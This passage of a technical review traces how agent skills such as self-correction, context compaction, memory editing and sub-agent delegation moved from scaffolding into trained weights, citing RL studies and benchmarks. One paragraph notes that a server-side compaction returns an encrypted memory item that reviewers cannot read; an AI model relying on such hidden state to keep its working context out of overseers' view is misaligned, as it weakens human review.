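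The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 (2025) on a large set of synthetic tool-use records, then put it through several stages of reinforcement learning. Lambert reports that for its successor, Kimi K3 (2026), scores and the average number of steps per task rose with the amount of computing power used for reinforcement learning, across eight kinds of agent task. The longer sequences of tool calls therefore came from training, not from a length set by a programmer.

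### Why AutoGPT and BabyAGI failed

In spring 2023, long before models had such training, the open-source programs AutoGPT and BabyAGI were attempts to combine planning and tools into an autonomous worker. A user gave the program a goal, and it repeatedly prompted a language model to divide the goal into tasks, carry them out and add new ones, with little or no human help. Both programs attracted great interest but seldom finished substantial work. McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, argues that a loop adds no ability to a model and just repeats whatever the model does, including its mistakes.

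McAteer illustrates this with a short calculation. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, a task of 20 steps succeeds with probability

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

At 90% per step the result is 12%, and at 99% it is 82%. The 95% is assumed, not measured from AutoGPT.

The calculation assumes that every step is necessary, that errors are independent, and that no error is repaired. Assuming independence can make the estimated success rate too low, because if errors cluster in a few hard tasks, more of the other tasks are completed without errors. In the extreme case, where the same 5% of runs contain all the errors, 95% of runs succeed.

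Repair makes an even bigger practical difference, because an agent can learn it. Suppose the agent notices and repairs a share r of its errors before they do any damage. Each step then succeeds with probability

1 − 0.05 × (1 − r)

If an agent with a 5% error rate per step repairs half its errors, its success rate over 20 steps rises from 36% to 60%. If it repairs four fifths, the success rate rises to 82%, the same as with a 1% error rate and no repairs. These figures leave out the time that repairs take and the actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email.

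The assumption that an agent never repairs its mistakes was often close to the truth for prompted models of that time. Yao and colleagues examined 50 failed ReAct attempts at HotpotQA questions and classed 47% as reasoning errors, including frequent cases where the model kept repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. In another 23%, a search returned nothing useful and the model had trouble finding a better query. These attempts used PaLM, an older model than those behind AutoGPT, but allowing more steps does not help any agent that keeps repeating a failed search.

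Developers responded by bringing back human review. In coding tools such as Cursor and Copilot, the user checked the model's suggestions and fixed the errors it had not corrected itself. Full autonomy remained difficult for some time. McAteer cites a test by the research company Answer.AI in which the first version of Devin, an autonomous coding agent, completed about 15% of its tasks. In McAteer's account, Claude Code succeeded with a similar degree of autonomy in 2025 because the models had become reliable enough.

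### Self-correction

Two methods from 2023 tried to use prompts to get models to correct their own mistakes. In Self-Refine, the same model writes a draft, criticises it, and revises it in response. The program repeats this until a stopping rule applies. In Reflexion, the model writes a short note after a failed attempt about what went wrong, and the program includes the note in the context of the next attempt. For the date bug, the model might write that the last patch changed the parser, but the leap-year rule is in another file.

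The Reflexion paper calls its method "verbal reinforcement learning", but the method never changes the model's weights. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) points out that it replaces gradient-based training with verbal self-reflection. The model benefits from a written reflection only while the program keeps supplying it. A programmer also has to decide when the model should reflect, and the method needs some sign that the attempt failed. If the model is the only judge of its own work, it may accept a mistake it has just made.

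Reinforcement learning can train a model to correct its own mistakes without a separate prompt for self-correction. If the model makes a mistake, corrects it and passes the tests, the attempt earns the full reward, and the update makes the whole sequence more likely, including the correction. Training on flawless demonstrations can't teach this, because they contain no mistakes to correct.

Developers can also put mistakes into the demonstrations. *Klear-AgentForge* collected wrong answers to programming problems from the 8-billion-parameter model it was going to train, gave them to stronger models along with the resulting error messages, and trained the model on the corrections that passed the tests. Its simulated tools also returned realistic errors, for invalid inputs or missing resources, so that the model would learn to continue after a failed call.

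Trained models now check their work without being told to. Yu and colleagues' model, for example, began to reread what it had written. It remained weaker at recovering from failed commands than at the other abilities measured, so models seem to have learned self-correction through training less completely than planning or tool calls.

How much a model gains from reinforcement learning also depends on what it could already do. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) cites work by Gandhi and colleagues on four behaviours: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the goal. Models that lacked these behaviours at the start improved less under identical reinforcement learning. Further pretraining on text with many examples of them made the later gains much larger. Reinforcement learning seems to have strengthened behaviours that the model had already learned weakly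 from ordinary text.

### Elicited or learned

This bears on how Sang and colleagues explain the whole shift. They argue that a prompted model's reasoning is elicited by the prompt and has not been learned. Let E be the worked examples in a chain-of-thought prompt, q the question, R the reasoning with steps r_1 to r_T, and a the answer. The probability that the model writes this reasoning and this answer is

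P(R, a | E, q) = [ Π_t P_θ(r_t | E, q, r_{<t}) ] · P_θ(a | E, q, R)

where Π_t means that the probabilities of all the steps are multiplied together. The prompt supplies E and leaves the weights θ as they were. Sang and colleagues add that pretraining text contains many questions and answers but few complete records of the reasoning in between. A chain-of-thought prompt is therefore unlike most of what the model was trained on, which is how they explain its fragility.

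A model that plans without such a prompt has to produce good reasoning from the question alone. Its chance of giving answer a is a sum over all the reasoning it might write:

P(a | q) = Σ_R P(R | q) · P(a | R, q)

Training has to raise the probability of useful reasoning, P(R | q), and of a correct answer given that reasoning, P(a | R, q). Neither probability is conditioned on examples, E, so the behaviour no longer depends on anyone supplying them.

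The formulas describe the difference well, but they don't show that a prompted model has learned nothing about reasoning, since every factor in the first one comes from the weights. The examples can favour some continuations over others, but if the weights gave every sound next step a negligible probability, no practical prompt would produce a sound argument. The request to think step by step contains no examples, so any competent reasoning that follows it must draw on earlier training.

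The ReAct experiments support this. The same kind of prompt helped the largest PaLM model but was the worst choice for the two smaller ones, so prompting worked only where the model had already learned enough in pretraining. Sang and colleagues also point to pretraining to explain why reinforcement learning is practical for language models. A pretrained model starts from useful guesses, whereas a classical reinforcement learner starts from random actions.

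"Elicited" is therefore a fair description of how the behaviour is triggered, but it doesn't explain where the ability came from. Reinforcement learning might only make the model use an existing ability by default, or it might also build an ability that no prompt could have brought out.

### New skills or more reliable ones

Researchers usually study whether training adds new skills by measuring pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. If training raises that 1% to 50%, the trained model is far ahead at k = 1, but the two models look almost equal after hundreds of attempts. If training adds a wholly new skill, the gap should remain at large k.

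Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models solved more problems than their base models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning when each had one attempt per problem. The base models solved more when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts per problem, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems in Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, than its trained version. Training had made the models more likely to follow the reasoning paths that earned rewards, and less likely to produce some correct solutions that were already rare.

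Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues took the hardest questions in one set that the models could solve and read the reasoning behind the correct answers. The base model gave at least one sound argument for 24 of the 25 questions, and the trained model for 23. Some of the base model's successful attempts at harder problems were long and included reflection on its own work. Training a model to imitate a stronger one, by contrast, did extend what it could solve.

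They tested single answers without tools, and suggested that repeated interaction with an environment might go further. But a later review, *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026), says that the base model's limits "remain largely unbreached", partly because of sparse rewards and the vast number of possible actions.

Zhai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen agent with 7 billion weights and a search tool on 200 questions. They then gave the base and trained models 64 attempts at each test question. On 100 questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, the base model solved 77 at least once and the trained model solved 81. The trained model solved five questions that the base model never solved, and failed on one that the base model had solved. They conclude that reinforcement learning expands what an agent can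 do.

Six questions are weak evidence for such a strong conclusion. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. On mathematics problems, which the training didn't cover, the same comparison gave three gains and three losses, so changes of this size also occur without any real improvement. A base model that solves a question in 1% of attempts will fail all 64 attempts about half the time. In the paper's analysis, training also mostly shifted probability among strategies that the base model already had.

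Their comparison with imitation is more convincing. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on expert records for the same 200 questions, and it solved only 73 of the 100. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the fine-tuned copy missed, and missed one that the copy solved. The copy's searches had also become much less varied, with about 15 different sequences per question, compared with 40 for the base model and 46 after reinforcement learning.

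The clearest evidence for new procedures comes from an artificial language. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of letters by known rules, so they could check every step. For example, if one rule replaces "ae" with "c" and another replaces "bc" with "a", the string "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for reaching the right final letter in the required format. The harder problems were too long to solve one rule at a time within the length limit.

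On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned valid shortcuts that never appeared as single steps in its pretraining data, such as going straight from "bae" to "a". These shortcuts became common only after thousands of training iterations, and the model then reused them on other problems.

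Fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts worked faster at first but then stalled. It trained the model to copy every step in a successful attempt, including invalid ones that happened to do no harm. GRPO compares successes with failures on the same problem, so it makes steps that are more common in the failures less likely.

Even here, the new procedures depended on pretraining. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how often shortening steps followed one another in the pretraining data. When these steps appeared mostly in isolation, models never reliably developed the shortcuts, even when the data contained as many shortening steps as in a more successful run.

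They found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, a general language model, when it was trained to simplify logic circuits. At four levels of difficulty beyond the length limit, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits within 16 attempts. Before training, the model rarely solved any, even with 1,024 attempts. The trained model also correctly applied one shortcut that training had never required, on 7 of 9 circuits.

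Three studies from 2025 suggest that reinforcement learning can teach models new ways to solve problems, under some conditions. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, models trained on a number puzzle could solve larger puzzles and build forms of solution absent from training, though some forms stayed difficult. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* found new combinations of skills only in models that had already mastered the separate skills. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, some models reached new strategies after a long period without visible progress, but ordinary training failed on problems the base model never solved, because the model never earned a reward.

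Qu reconciles the two sides by separating two properties of a model before training: whether it has the component skills, and whether it ever produces a complete solution. The test used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. F turns 47215 into 72154, which G then turns into 02154. Qu taught three small models both operations separately, until they performed each almost perfectly. None of them solved any held-out problem that combined the two, even with 64 attempts.

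Reinforcement learning then left two of the three models at zero, because GRPO has nothing to reinforce when every attempt in a group fails. When Qu first showed one of these models, Qwen3-1.7B, 100 examples of combined operations, it solved 6% of the problems on a single attempt before reinforcement learning and 45% after. Its pass@64 also rose from 18% to 48%, so reinforcement learning did more than make existing successes more consistent. With 300 examples, the model went from 75% to 99%, mostly by becoming more reliable.

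This fits most of the conflicting results. When a base model already produces complete solutions fairly often, as in many of Yue and colleagues' tests, reinforcement learning mainly makes them more frequent. When complete solutions are very rare but their parts are present, it can build procedures that the base model almost never produces. When no attempt earns a reward, it has no effect until someone supplies examples, hints or easier tasks. The experiments used models of at most 32 billion weights, and some used only a few hundred training problems. Moonshot created more than 51 million separate test environments to train Kimi K3, and training on that scale can find and reinforce successes that would seem impossible in a small experiment.

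The third of Qu's models, Gemma-3-1B, had also failed every held-out problem before training, yet reinforcement learning raised its average success rate to 48%. It needed only a few initial successes to learn from. According to the training logs, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before training. An evaluator who tested it only on the 150 held-out problems would have found no sign of the skill.

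## Memory, long tasks and delegation: from external modules to trained behaviour

Every plan, search and correction depends on what is in the model's context. The scaffold resends the history with each call, and on a long task that history outgrows the context window. The scaffold then has to leave some of it out, and the model can't use the missing parts. The first version of ChatGPT could take in about 4,000 tokens, which two or three source files would fill.

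Context windows are far larger now. Xiaomi's training report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with contexts of up to a million tokens, although the average attempt used only 110,000 to 150,000. But a smaller window with good summaries can work as well as a larger one. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested a fine-tuned version of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion weights, on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It solved 59.5% with a window of 160,000 tokens, and 59.8% with a window of 80,000 tokens and summaries of whatever no longer fitted.

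### Memory built by hand

The early solutions to this problem were separate programs. In retrieval memory, the scaffold saves notes or old turns in a database. A small second model converts each note into a vector, a list of numbers, so that notes on similar subjects get similar vectors. Before the next call, the scaffold converts the current request the same way, finds the closest notes and pastes them into the context. An agent repairing the date bug could then recover an error message from two hundred calls earlier.

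Searching by similarity can miss important notes. Someone about to edit the parser needs to see the note "Leave the parser alone until Friday", but a search for notes about leap years may not find it.

Other scaffolds drop the oldest turns (a sliding window) or prompt a model for a summary once the history passes a set length. In all of these designs, a programmer chose the rule, which does not depend on what the model is about to do.

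Zhang, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory as Action*, compared several such rules on tasks that bundle two to eight separate questions into one. Qwen2.5-14B answered 44.4% of the questions on its own, 49.5% with a sliding window of 8,000 tokens, and 50.1% when the scaffold added a summary of what it had dropped. With A-MEM, the most elaborate method, which organises past experience into a network of linked notes, it answered 39.9%, fewer than on its own.

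### Editing the context as an action

Zhang and colleagues then trained the model to manage its own context, in a system called MemAct. Its set of actions is

A = A_task ∪ A_mem

where A_task contains ordinary actions such as searches, and A_mem contains edits to the history. ReAct had enlarged the set of actions in the same way to make room for thoughts. The difference is that a thought only adds text to the context, while a memory action can also remove some.

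The scaffold numbers every record in the history. Suppose that in the hunt for the date bug, record 1 lists the repository's files, record 2 is the error message, record 3 is a long time-zone file that turned out to be irrelevant, and record 4 is the date function. The model can output a memory action that names records 1 and 3 and adds a note, such as "time-zone code not involved, check the leap-year rule". In simplified notation, the new history is

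H′ = { z_i ∈ H : i ∉ D } ⊕ (D, n)

Here z_i is record i, D is the set of numbers to delete, n is the note, and ⊕ means "followed by". The next call contains records 2 and 4 and the note, which gets its own number so the model can delete it later.

Without training, even strong models used the memory tool badly. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 ignored it, called it repeatedly, or lost track of the task after an edit. The researchers therefore began with imitation. They had DeepSeek-V3.1 work through tasks while a program monitored the length of the context. The program suggested a memory action above 8,000 tokens and required one above 16,000. The researchers kept the successful attempts, removed the program's reminders, and trained Qwen on the resulting records. Qwen thus learned to manage its memory without the reminders DeepSeek-V3.1 had needed, a direct case of a model absorbing the work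 of its scaffolding.

In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, an attempt earned 1 for success, −0.1 for exceeding 20,000 tokens of context or 40 steps, and 0 otherwise. The training software split each attempt into segments at every memory action, as He and colleagues do at a compaction, and gave all the segments the same advantage. The model generates the memory actions too, so the update also affects them. If attempts that delete the time-zone file succeed more often than attempts that delete the error message, the model becomes more likely to delete the time-zone file.

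The trained model answered 59.1% of the questions, up from 55.3% after imitation alone. A model with the same two stages of training but no memory actions answered 51.4%. The gap between these two models was widest on the longest tasks. With eight questions to answer, MemAct scored 54.3% and the version without memory actions scored 39.3%, although neither had trained on more than three questions at a time.

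In one ablation, Zhang and colleagues forced the model to edit every five turns but still let it decide what to keep. Accuracy fell from 59.1% to 58.2%, which is probably within the noise. The fixed schedule was slightly better on tasks with two questions and 2.7 points worse on tasks with eight. Letting the model choose when to edit therefore contributed little here, and a counter in the scaffold could nearly replace it.

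The model learned deletion habits that nobody had specified. The 14-billion-parameter version tended to remove about two records at a time while working on a question and about six after finishing one. But it cannot restore what it deletes, so if a deleted detail becomes relevant later, the model has to find it again. A single reward at the end also gives little indication of which deletion caused a failure.

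The trained model now chooses the records, words the note and determines when to make the edit. Software still numbers the records, carries out the deletion and applies both limits.

### Training the summaries

Most systems that developers have put into use are more conservative than MemAct. Software decides when to compact, and training affects only what the model writes at that point. If h is the history, q a fixed request for a summary, and I the original instructions, then

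m ∼ π_θ(· | h ⊕ q)

h̃ = (I, m, last k turns)

The procedure C that builds the context is still a program, but the policy now generates one of its inputs, the summary m. The shortened history h̃ replaces h.

Li and colleagues first measured how much the summary matters by keeping GLM-4.7-Flash, a 30-billion-weight model, as the worker and changing only the model that wrote its summaries. The worker solved 49.0% of the SWE-bench sample with the worst summariser, 50.5% with its own summaries, and 55.5% with the best summariser. An evaluator who saw only the final scores might have attributed the 6.5-point difference between the worst and best summarisers to the worker.

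They then trained both skills together. The scaffold triggered a summary when fewer than 10,240 tokens of the context window remained, at most three times per attempt, and kept the last two turns word for word. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, where "Flash" is GLM-4.7-Flash and "Air" is GLM-4.5-Air.

| Version | Flash, SWE-bench | Flash, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Air, SWE-bench | Air, Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
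|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RL, no compaction | 47.3 | 14.6 | 57.8 | 18.0 |
| No RL, compaction in the test | 50.5 | 13.5 | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| RL without compaction, none in the test | 52.5 | 16.9 | 58.3 | 20.2 |
| Same weights, compaction in the test | 48.2 | 12.4 | 62.5 | 23.6 |
| RL with compaction, summaries masked | 54.5 | 12.4 | 64.5 | 21.7 |
| RL with compaction, summaries trained | 56.0 | 20.2 | 66.4 | 26.2 |

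Switching on compaction after ordinary reinforcement learning improved the larger model but hurt the smaller one, whose score fell from 52.5% to 48.2%. Training with compacted histories removed the problem on SWE-bench even when the loss mask excluded the summaries, so much of that gain came from learning to continue from a summary. Including the summaries in the loss added only 1.5 points, or three tasks out of 200. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the smaller model's entire gain came from training on the summaries, but it amounted to only seven tasks.

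The summaries also grew longer and more detailed during training when they counted towards the update, and shrank when they did not. The method has since been used in training GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

Compaction adds a particular difficulty to credit assignment. If the trainer places the final reward at the end of every segment, a summary from early in the attempt looks as if it came just before the success. Li and colleagues use a critic, as in PPO, and multiply the advantages in each segment by

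(γλ)^N

where N is the number of tokens the model produced in later segments, and γ and λ are settings whose product is slightly below 1. Distant segments then get less credit. Without this correction the larger model's score on SWE-bench fell from 66.4% to 63.0%.

Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, argue that the final reward is too noisy a guide to any one summary, because so much happens afterwards. Their more direct signal rests on a simple idea, that a good summary should leave the model's behaviour as it was. After each compaction they compute

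D(m) = E[ Σ_j KL( π_θ(· | h̃, y_{<j}) ‖ π_θ(· | h, y_{<j}) ) ]

The y_j are the tokens the model produces after the compaction, and y_{<j} is everything between the compaction and token j. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. If the summary omits the path of the date file, the model with the short history starts searching for the file, whereas with the full history it would have opened it at once. D is then large, so the summary gets a low reward.

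This signal needs no extra attempts, since the trainer only evaluates text that already exists. With a 4-billion-weight Qwen model and a 32,000-token limit, training on both the signal and the task reward scored 4.3 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 4.6 higher on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult research questions, than training on the task reward alone. Because the signal treats the model's behaviour with the full history as the standard, including any mistakes, the task reward still has to correct those mistakes.

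### Compaction in products

The coding company Cursor trains its model Composer in the same general way. In *Training Composer for longer horizons*, Cassano and Rush compare this method with prompted compaction. The earlier prompt was thousands of tokens long, with nearly a dozen sections on what to preserve, and produced summaries of more than 5,000 tokens. The trained model needs little more than "Please summarize the conversation" and writes about 1,000 tokens. On Cursor's own benchmark, the trained method halves the error that compaction causes.

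Training has in effect reduced a long part of the scaffold to one sentence, because the model has learned what that part used to state explicitly. The rest of the scaffold remains. Reaching a fixed token count still triggers the summary, and the software still carries over the plan, the remaining tasks and the number of earlier summaries.

OpenAI's Codex went through a similar change. Bolin recounts that in an early version, the user had to type a command to compact the conversation, and Codex then sent the model the history with instructions for summarising it. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) introduced the company's first model "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows" through compaction. OpenAI says the model can work coherently over millions of tokens and has worked on internal tasks for more than 24 hours.

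GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 77.9% on SWE-bench Verified, up from its predecessor's 73.7%. The newer model also ran at a higher reasoning setting, and the announcement includes no ablation, so how much of the gain came from compaction is unknown.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found no benefit from compaction when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's usual scaffold and under an hour in Codex. A simple scaffold with automatic compaction also seemed to do worse than METR's own. The task sets differed somewhat, and METR calls the finding preliminary. It suspects that Codex suits other kinds of work and that the simple scaffold had received less refinement. Still, evaluators can't assume that a compacting scaffold will bring out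 a model's best performance just because its developer says it was trained for compaction.

According to OpenAI's *Compaction*, the outside developer sets the threshold at which compaction starts, 200,000 tokens in the example, and OpenAI's server does the compaction. The server returns an encrypted item that carries the earlier state forward and that people are not meant to interpret. A reviewer can read the original history and the agent's later actions but not the memory that connects them, whereas a plain-text summary like Composer's at least lets a reviewer see what the agent is working from.

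### From fixed teams to trained delegation

Delegation is another way around the context limit, because a sub-agent has its own context and sends back only its result. If the sub-agent reads forty files to find one function, the main agent's context grows by only a few lines.

The first systems of this kind had fixed roles. MetaGPT, from 2023, imitated a software company with a product manager, an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a tester. Each role was defined mostly by its prompt and passed a prescribed type of document to the next. A two-line fix would go through the same organisation as a new application, because the programmer had chosen the roles before seeing the task. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines an agent swarm as a system in which an orchestrator creates the sub-agents during the work, with roles and tools that suit the task.

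Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 to act as an orchestrator. According to the company's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the model received tools to create sub-agents and assign them tasks. Many of the training tasks, such as searching many independent sources or downloading large numbers of files, were too large for one agent to finish within its step limit. The prompts did not include instructions to work in parallel.

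The sub-agents were frozen copies of earlier versions of the model, and training changed only the orchestrator's weights. A sub-agent's reply counted as an observation, like an error message from the shell.

Moonshot froze the sub-agents because credit is so hard to assign in a group. Suppose an orchestrator divides a task among five sub-agents, each of which independently gets its part right 90% of the time, and the answer is correct only if all five do. The attempt fails with probability

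1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

In a failed attempt, the average number of sub-agents that made a mistake is 0.5 / 0.41 ≈ 1.2. Training every sub-agent on the final result would therefore penalise nearly four that did their work properly. It would also reward a sub-agent that made a mistake whenever the final answer was still correct. And if all the agents learn at once, the orchestrator has to learn to use helpers whose abilities keep changing. Freezing the sub-agents avoids both problems, but they then learn nothing about working for an orchestrator.

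The orchestrator's reward had three parts:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The last part, r_perf, scores the final result. The first part rewards creating sub-agents, because without it the model tended to end up doing everything itself. That reward alone would encourage the model to start many sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so r_finish rewards subtasks that sub-agents complete. Moonshot reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so by the end the reward depended only on the final result.

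Moonshot also limited the length of attempts by what it calls critical steps:

CriticalSteps = Σ_t ( S_main(t) + max_i S_sub,i(t) )

For each stage t, this adds the orchestrator's steps to those of the slowest sub-agent. If the orchestrator takes one step to start three sub-agents that need 10, 12 and 30 steps, the stage counts as 31 steps. If it divides the same 52 steps of work more evenly, into 17, 17 and 18, the stage counts as 19. The measure therefore favours a balanced division and limits waiting time, but it does not limit total computation. A fourth sub-agent that duplicated ten steps of another's work would add nothing to the count.

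On WideSearch, a benchmark for gathering many facts from the web, the swarm reached a given level of quality 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, and its final score was 79.0%, compared with the single agent's 72.7%. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard research questions, the score rose from 60.6% to 78.4%.

About 14 of the 17.8 points in that second gain were available without delegation. In the report, a single K2.5 agent reached 74.9% on BrowseComp with a crude scaffold rule that discards the accumulated history when the context fills up. The comparisons with a single agent also don't isolate the effect of training the orchestrator, because even a swarm with an untrained orchestrator has fresh contexts and more computing power.

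In K2.5, the weights now determine whether to delegate, how many sub-agents to start, when to start them and what task to give each. The scaffold still has to create the sub-agents, run them in parallel, supply their tools, return their answers and enforce the limit on steps. It can also allow fewer sub-agents than the orchestrator requests.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps for K2.5, and 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps for its successor, K2.6. It treats the K2.6 figures as a product description, not a reproducible training result. Among the industrial systems it covers, K2.5 was the only one whose developer had publicly disclosed training the orchestrator with reinforcement learning. Claude Code can also start sub-agents, but the survey counts this only as evidence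 about the harness. A model trained to delegate can look the same from the outside as one instructed to do so.

*SwarmResearch* (2026) offers a small sign that delegating well depends on the model's weights. In one experiment, the orchestrator couldn't write instructions or contribute ideas, only pick which earlier solution a sub-agent should build on next. The sub-agents ran on MiniMax-M2.5, but that model struggled as an orchestrator even in this reduced role, so the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead. This is a remark about the set-up, not a measured comparison, but it suggests that a tool for starting sub-agents is of limited use to a model that chooses badly.

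### Recursive language models

A recursive language model combines external memory with delegation. The scaffold keeps a long input in a programming environment instead of the model's context. The model writes code that cuts the input into pieces, calls a model on each piece, and combines the answers, so no single call has to read the whole input.

This method can work with or without special training. Prime Intellect, an AI company, uses it for coding with existing open models. In *Testing whether language model harnesses transfer the wrong strategy*, Hurley (2026) compared a 30-billion-weight Qwen model with and without an adapter, a small set of additional weights trained for this way of working. On short counting tasks, the model scored 0.469 with the adapter and 0.219 without it. Hurley also describes an experiment by Ben Burtenshaw, who trained a 4-billion-weight model on inputs of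 32,000 tokens and found that the skill carried over to inputs of 256,000.

Hurley's main question was whether a model trained to split its input and combine the results would also do so when this gives the wrong answer. The model can count the emails that contain a link by counting them in each piece and adding up the results. If it counts the people who sent emails this way, it may count the same person more than once. For example, if Alice and Bob appear in the first piece and Alice, Bob and Carol in the second, adding gives five people instead of three.

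The adapter didn't make double-counting more common: the model counted people twice in 3 of 26 runs both with and without it. The accuracy figures were less stable, and one measure of harm moved from −0.08 to −0.46 when only the random seed changed. The predicted failure requires the two tasks to lead the model through similar steps, and Hurley never checked whether they did. The experiment therefore leaves open whether a learned way of dividing work can carry over to tasks it doesn't fit.

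## Testing absorption by taking the scaffold away

A researcher can test whether a model has learned to delegate or is only following its prompt by deleting the instruction to delegate. If the model still delegates, it doesn't need the instruction, although it may have been able to delegate without it before training.

A full removal test therefore compares two models. The researcher starts from one set of weights and trains two copies on the same tasks for the same number of steps, one with a piece of scaffolding and one without. Both copies then attempt new tasks without it. If S(x, y) is the success rate after training under condition x and testing under condition y, the amount absorbed is

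S(with, without) − S(without, without)

A high S(with, with) is not evidence of absorption, because the scaffold still supplies part of the context during the test. A model that had learned only to follow written advice would also score well as long as it kept receiving that advice.

Two methods of training with "skills" show the problem. A skill here is a short piece of written advice, such as a reminder to clean an object before putting it away. SkillRL keeps a library of skills that a stronger model updates during training, and Evolving-RL draws its skills from the model's own experience. *PATS* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested SkillRL with and without its library, and *SkillScaffold* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did the same for Evolving-RL. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. The last column is for GRPO without skills in training or testing.

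| Method and benchmark | Model size | Tested with skills | Tested without skills | GRPO, no skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillRL, ALFWorld | 1.5 billion | 71.9 | 47.4 | 67.9 |
| SkillRL, ALFWorld | 7 billion | 91.4 | 84.8 | 71.7 |
| Evolving-RL, WebShop | 8 billion | 41.8 | 27.7 | 36.5 |

The smaller SkillRL model beat GRPO by 4 points with its skill library, but the same weights scored 20 points below GRPO without it. The larger model kept most of its advantage without the library. All three trained models in the table beat GRPO when the skills were present, so testing only with skills couldn't have revealed this difference. GRPO is an imperfect control because SkillRL also fine-tunes the model on examples containing skills before reinforcement learning starts.

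### Skills for tasks the model keeps failing

Training a model with advice in its prompt may not change what it does when the advice is removed. A GRPO update makes a good output a_t more likely in its context c_t, and here c_t contains the advice. The update directly trains the model to clean the soap after reading a reminder to clean it. Whether the model also cleans the soap without the reminder depends on how far the change carries over to other contexts.

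Zhong and colleagues' method, SkillScaffold, trains on both kinds of context. A Qwen model with 8 billion weights attempts the tasks and also writes the skills. It first makes four attempts at a task without help, then drafts four skills from the record of what happened. The training software scores each draft s on each recorded attempt τ:

d(s, τ) = ℓ(τ | s) − ℓ(τ | no skill)

Here ℓ is the average log-probability that the model gives to its own tokens in the attempt. A useful skill should make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. When the attempts include both successes and failures, the draft's score is half its average d over the successes minus half its average d over the failures. When every attempt failed, the score uses only the failures. If the best draft has a positive score, it goes into the prompt for four more attempts. Otherwise those attempts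 also run without help. All eight attempts form one GRPO group.

In ALFWorld, the software supplied a skill for almost every task on which all four unaided attempts had failed, but seldom for tasks on which all four had succeeded. The success rate over the next four attempts rose by 21.1 points after four failures and by 5.4 points after mixed results, and fell by 2.3 points after four successes. The skill was still in the prompt when the 21.1-point gain was measured, so the gain shows that skills help the model find successes to learn from, not that the model has absorbed them. The reported WebShop model used a different variant, which writes a skill only when at least one unaided attempt succeeds.

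To test for absorption, Zhong and colleagues took training tasks on which skills had helped an early version of the model, then compared the early and later versions on those tasks with skills disabled. One ALFWorld task was to put a clean bar of soap on a countertop. The early model skipped the cleaning unless it was given a skill that included that step, while the later model cleaned the soap without one. The table shows the rise in success on these selected tasks and then the final scores on the ordinary tests, also without skills. ScienceWorld simulates school science experiments, and τ²-Bench simulates customer service.

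| Benchmark | Rise on selected tasks, in points (95% interval) | GRPO, final score | SkillScaffold, final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 19.7 (0.0 to 39.5) | 36.5 | 45.1 |
| ALFWorld | 29.6 (20.4 to 38.9) | 85.6 | 94.8 |
| ScienceWorld | 65.0 (56.0 to 73.5) | 72.9 | 77.1 |
| τ²-Bench | 16.6 (10.7 to 22.5) | 60.0 | 63.4 |

The WebShop interval touches zero, so that rise could be chance. The other three rises are too large to be sampling noise alone, but the choice of tasks can inflate them. Suppose the early model solves a task 30% of the time. It will fail four times in a row with probability 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24, and the task will then look like one where the model needs help. If the early success rate comes from those same four attempts, a later test will show a rise of about 30 points even if the model has learned nothing. Measuring the early rate on a fresh set of attempts would remove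 this effect.

Tasks that a model solves only with a hint are also the ones it is likely to learn to solve alone after any further training. The comparison has no second model trained on the same tasks without skills. The tasks also came from the training set, which in ScienceWorld had only 460 variations, so each came up five or six times on average.

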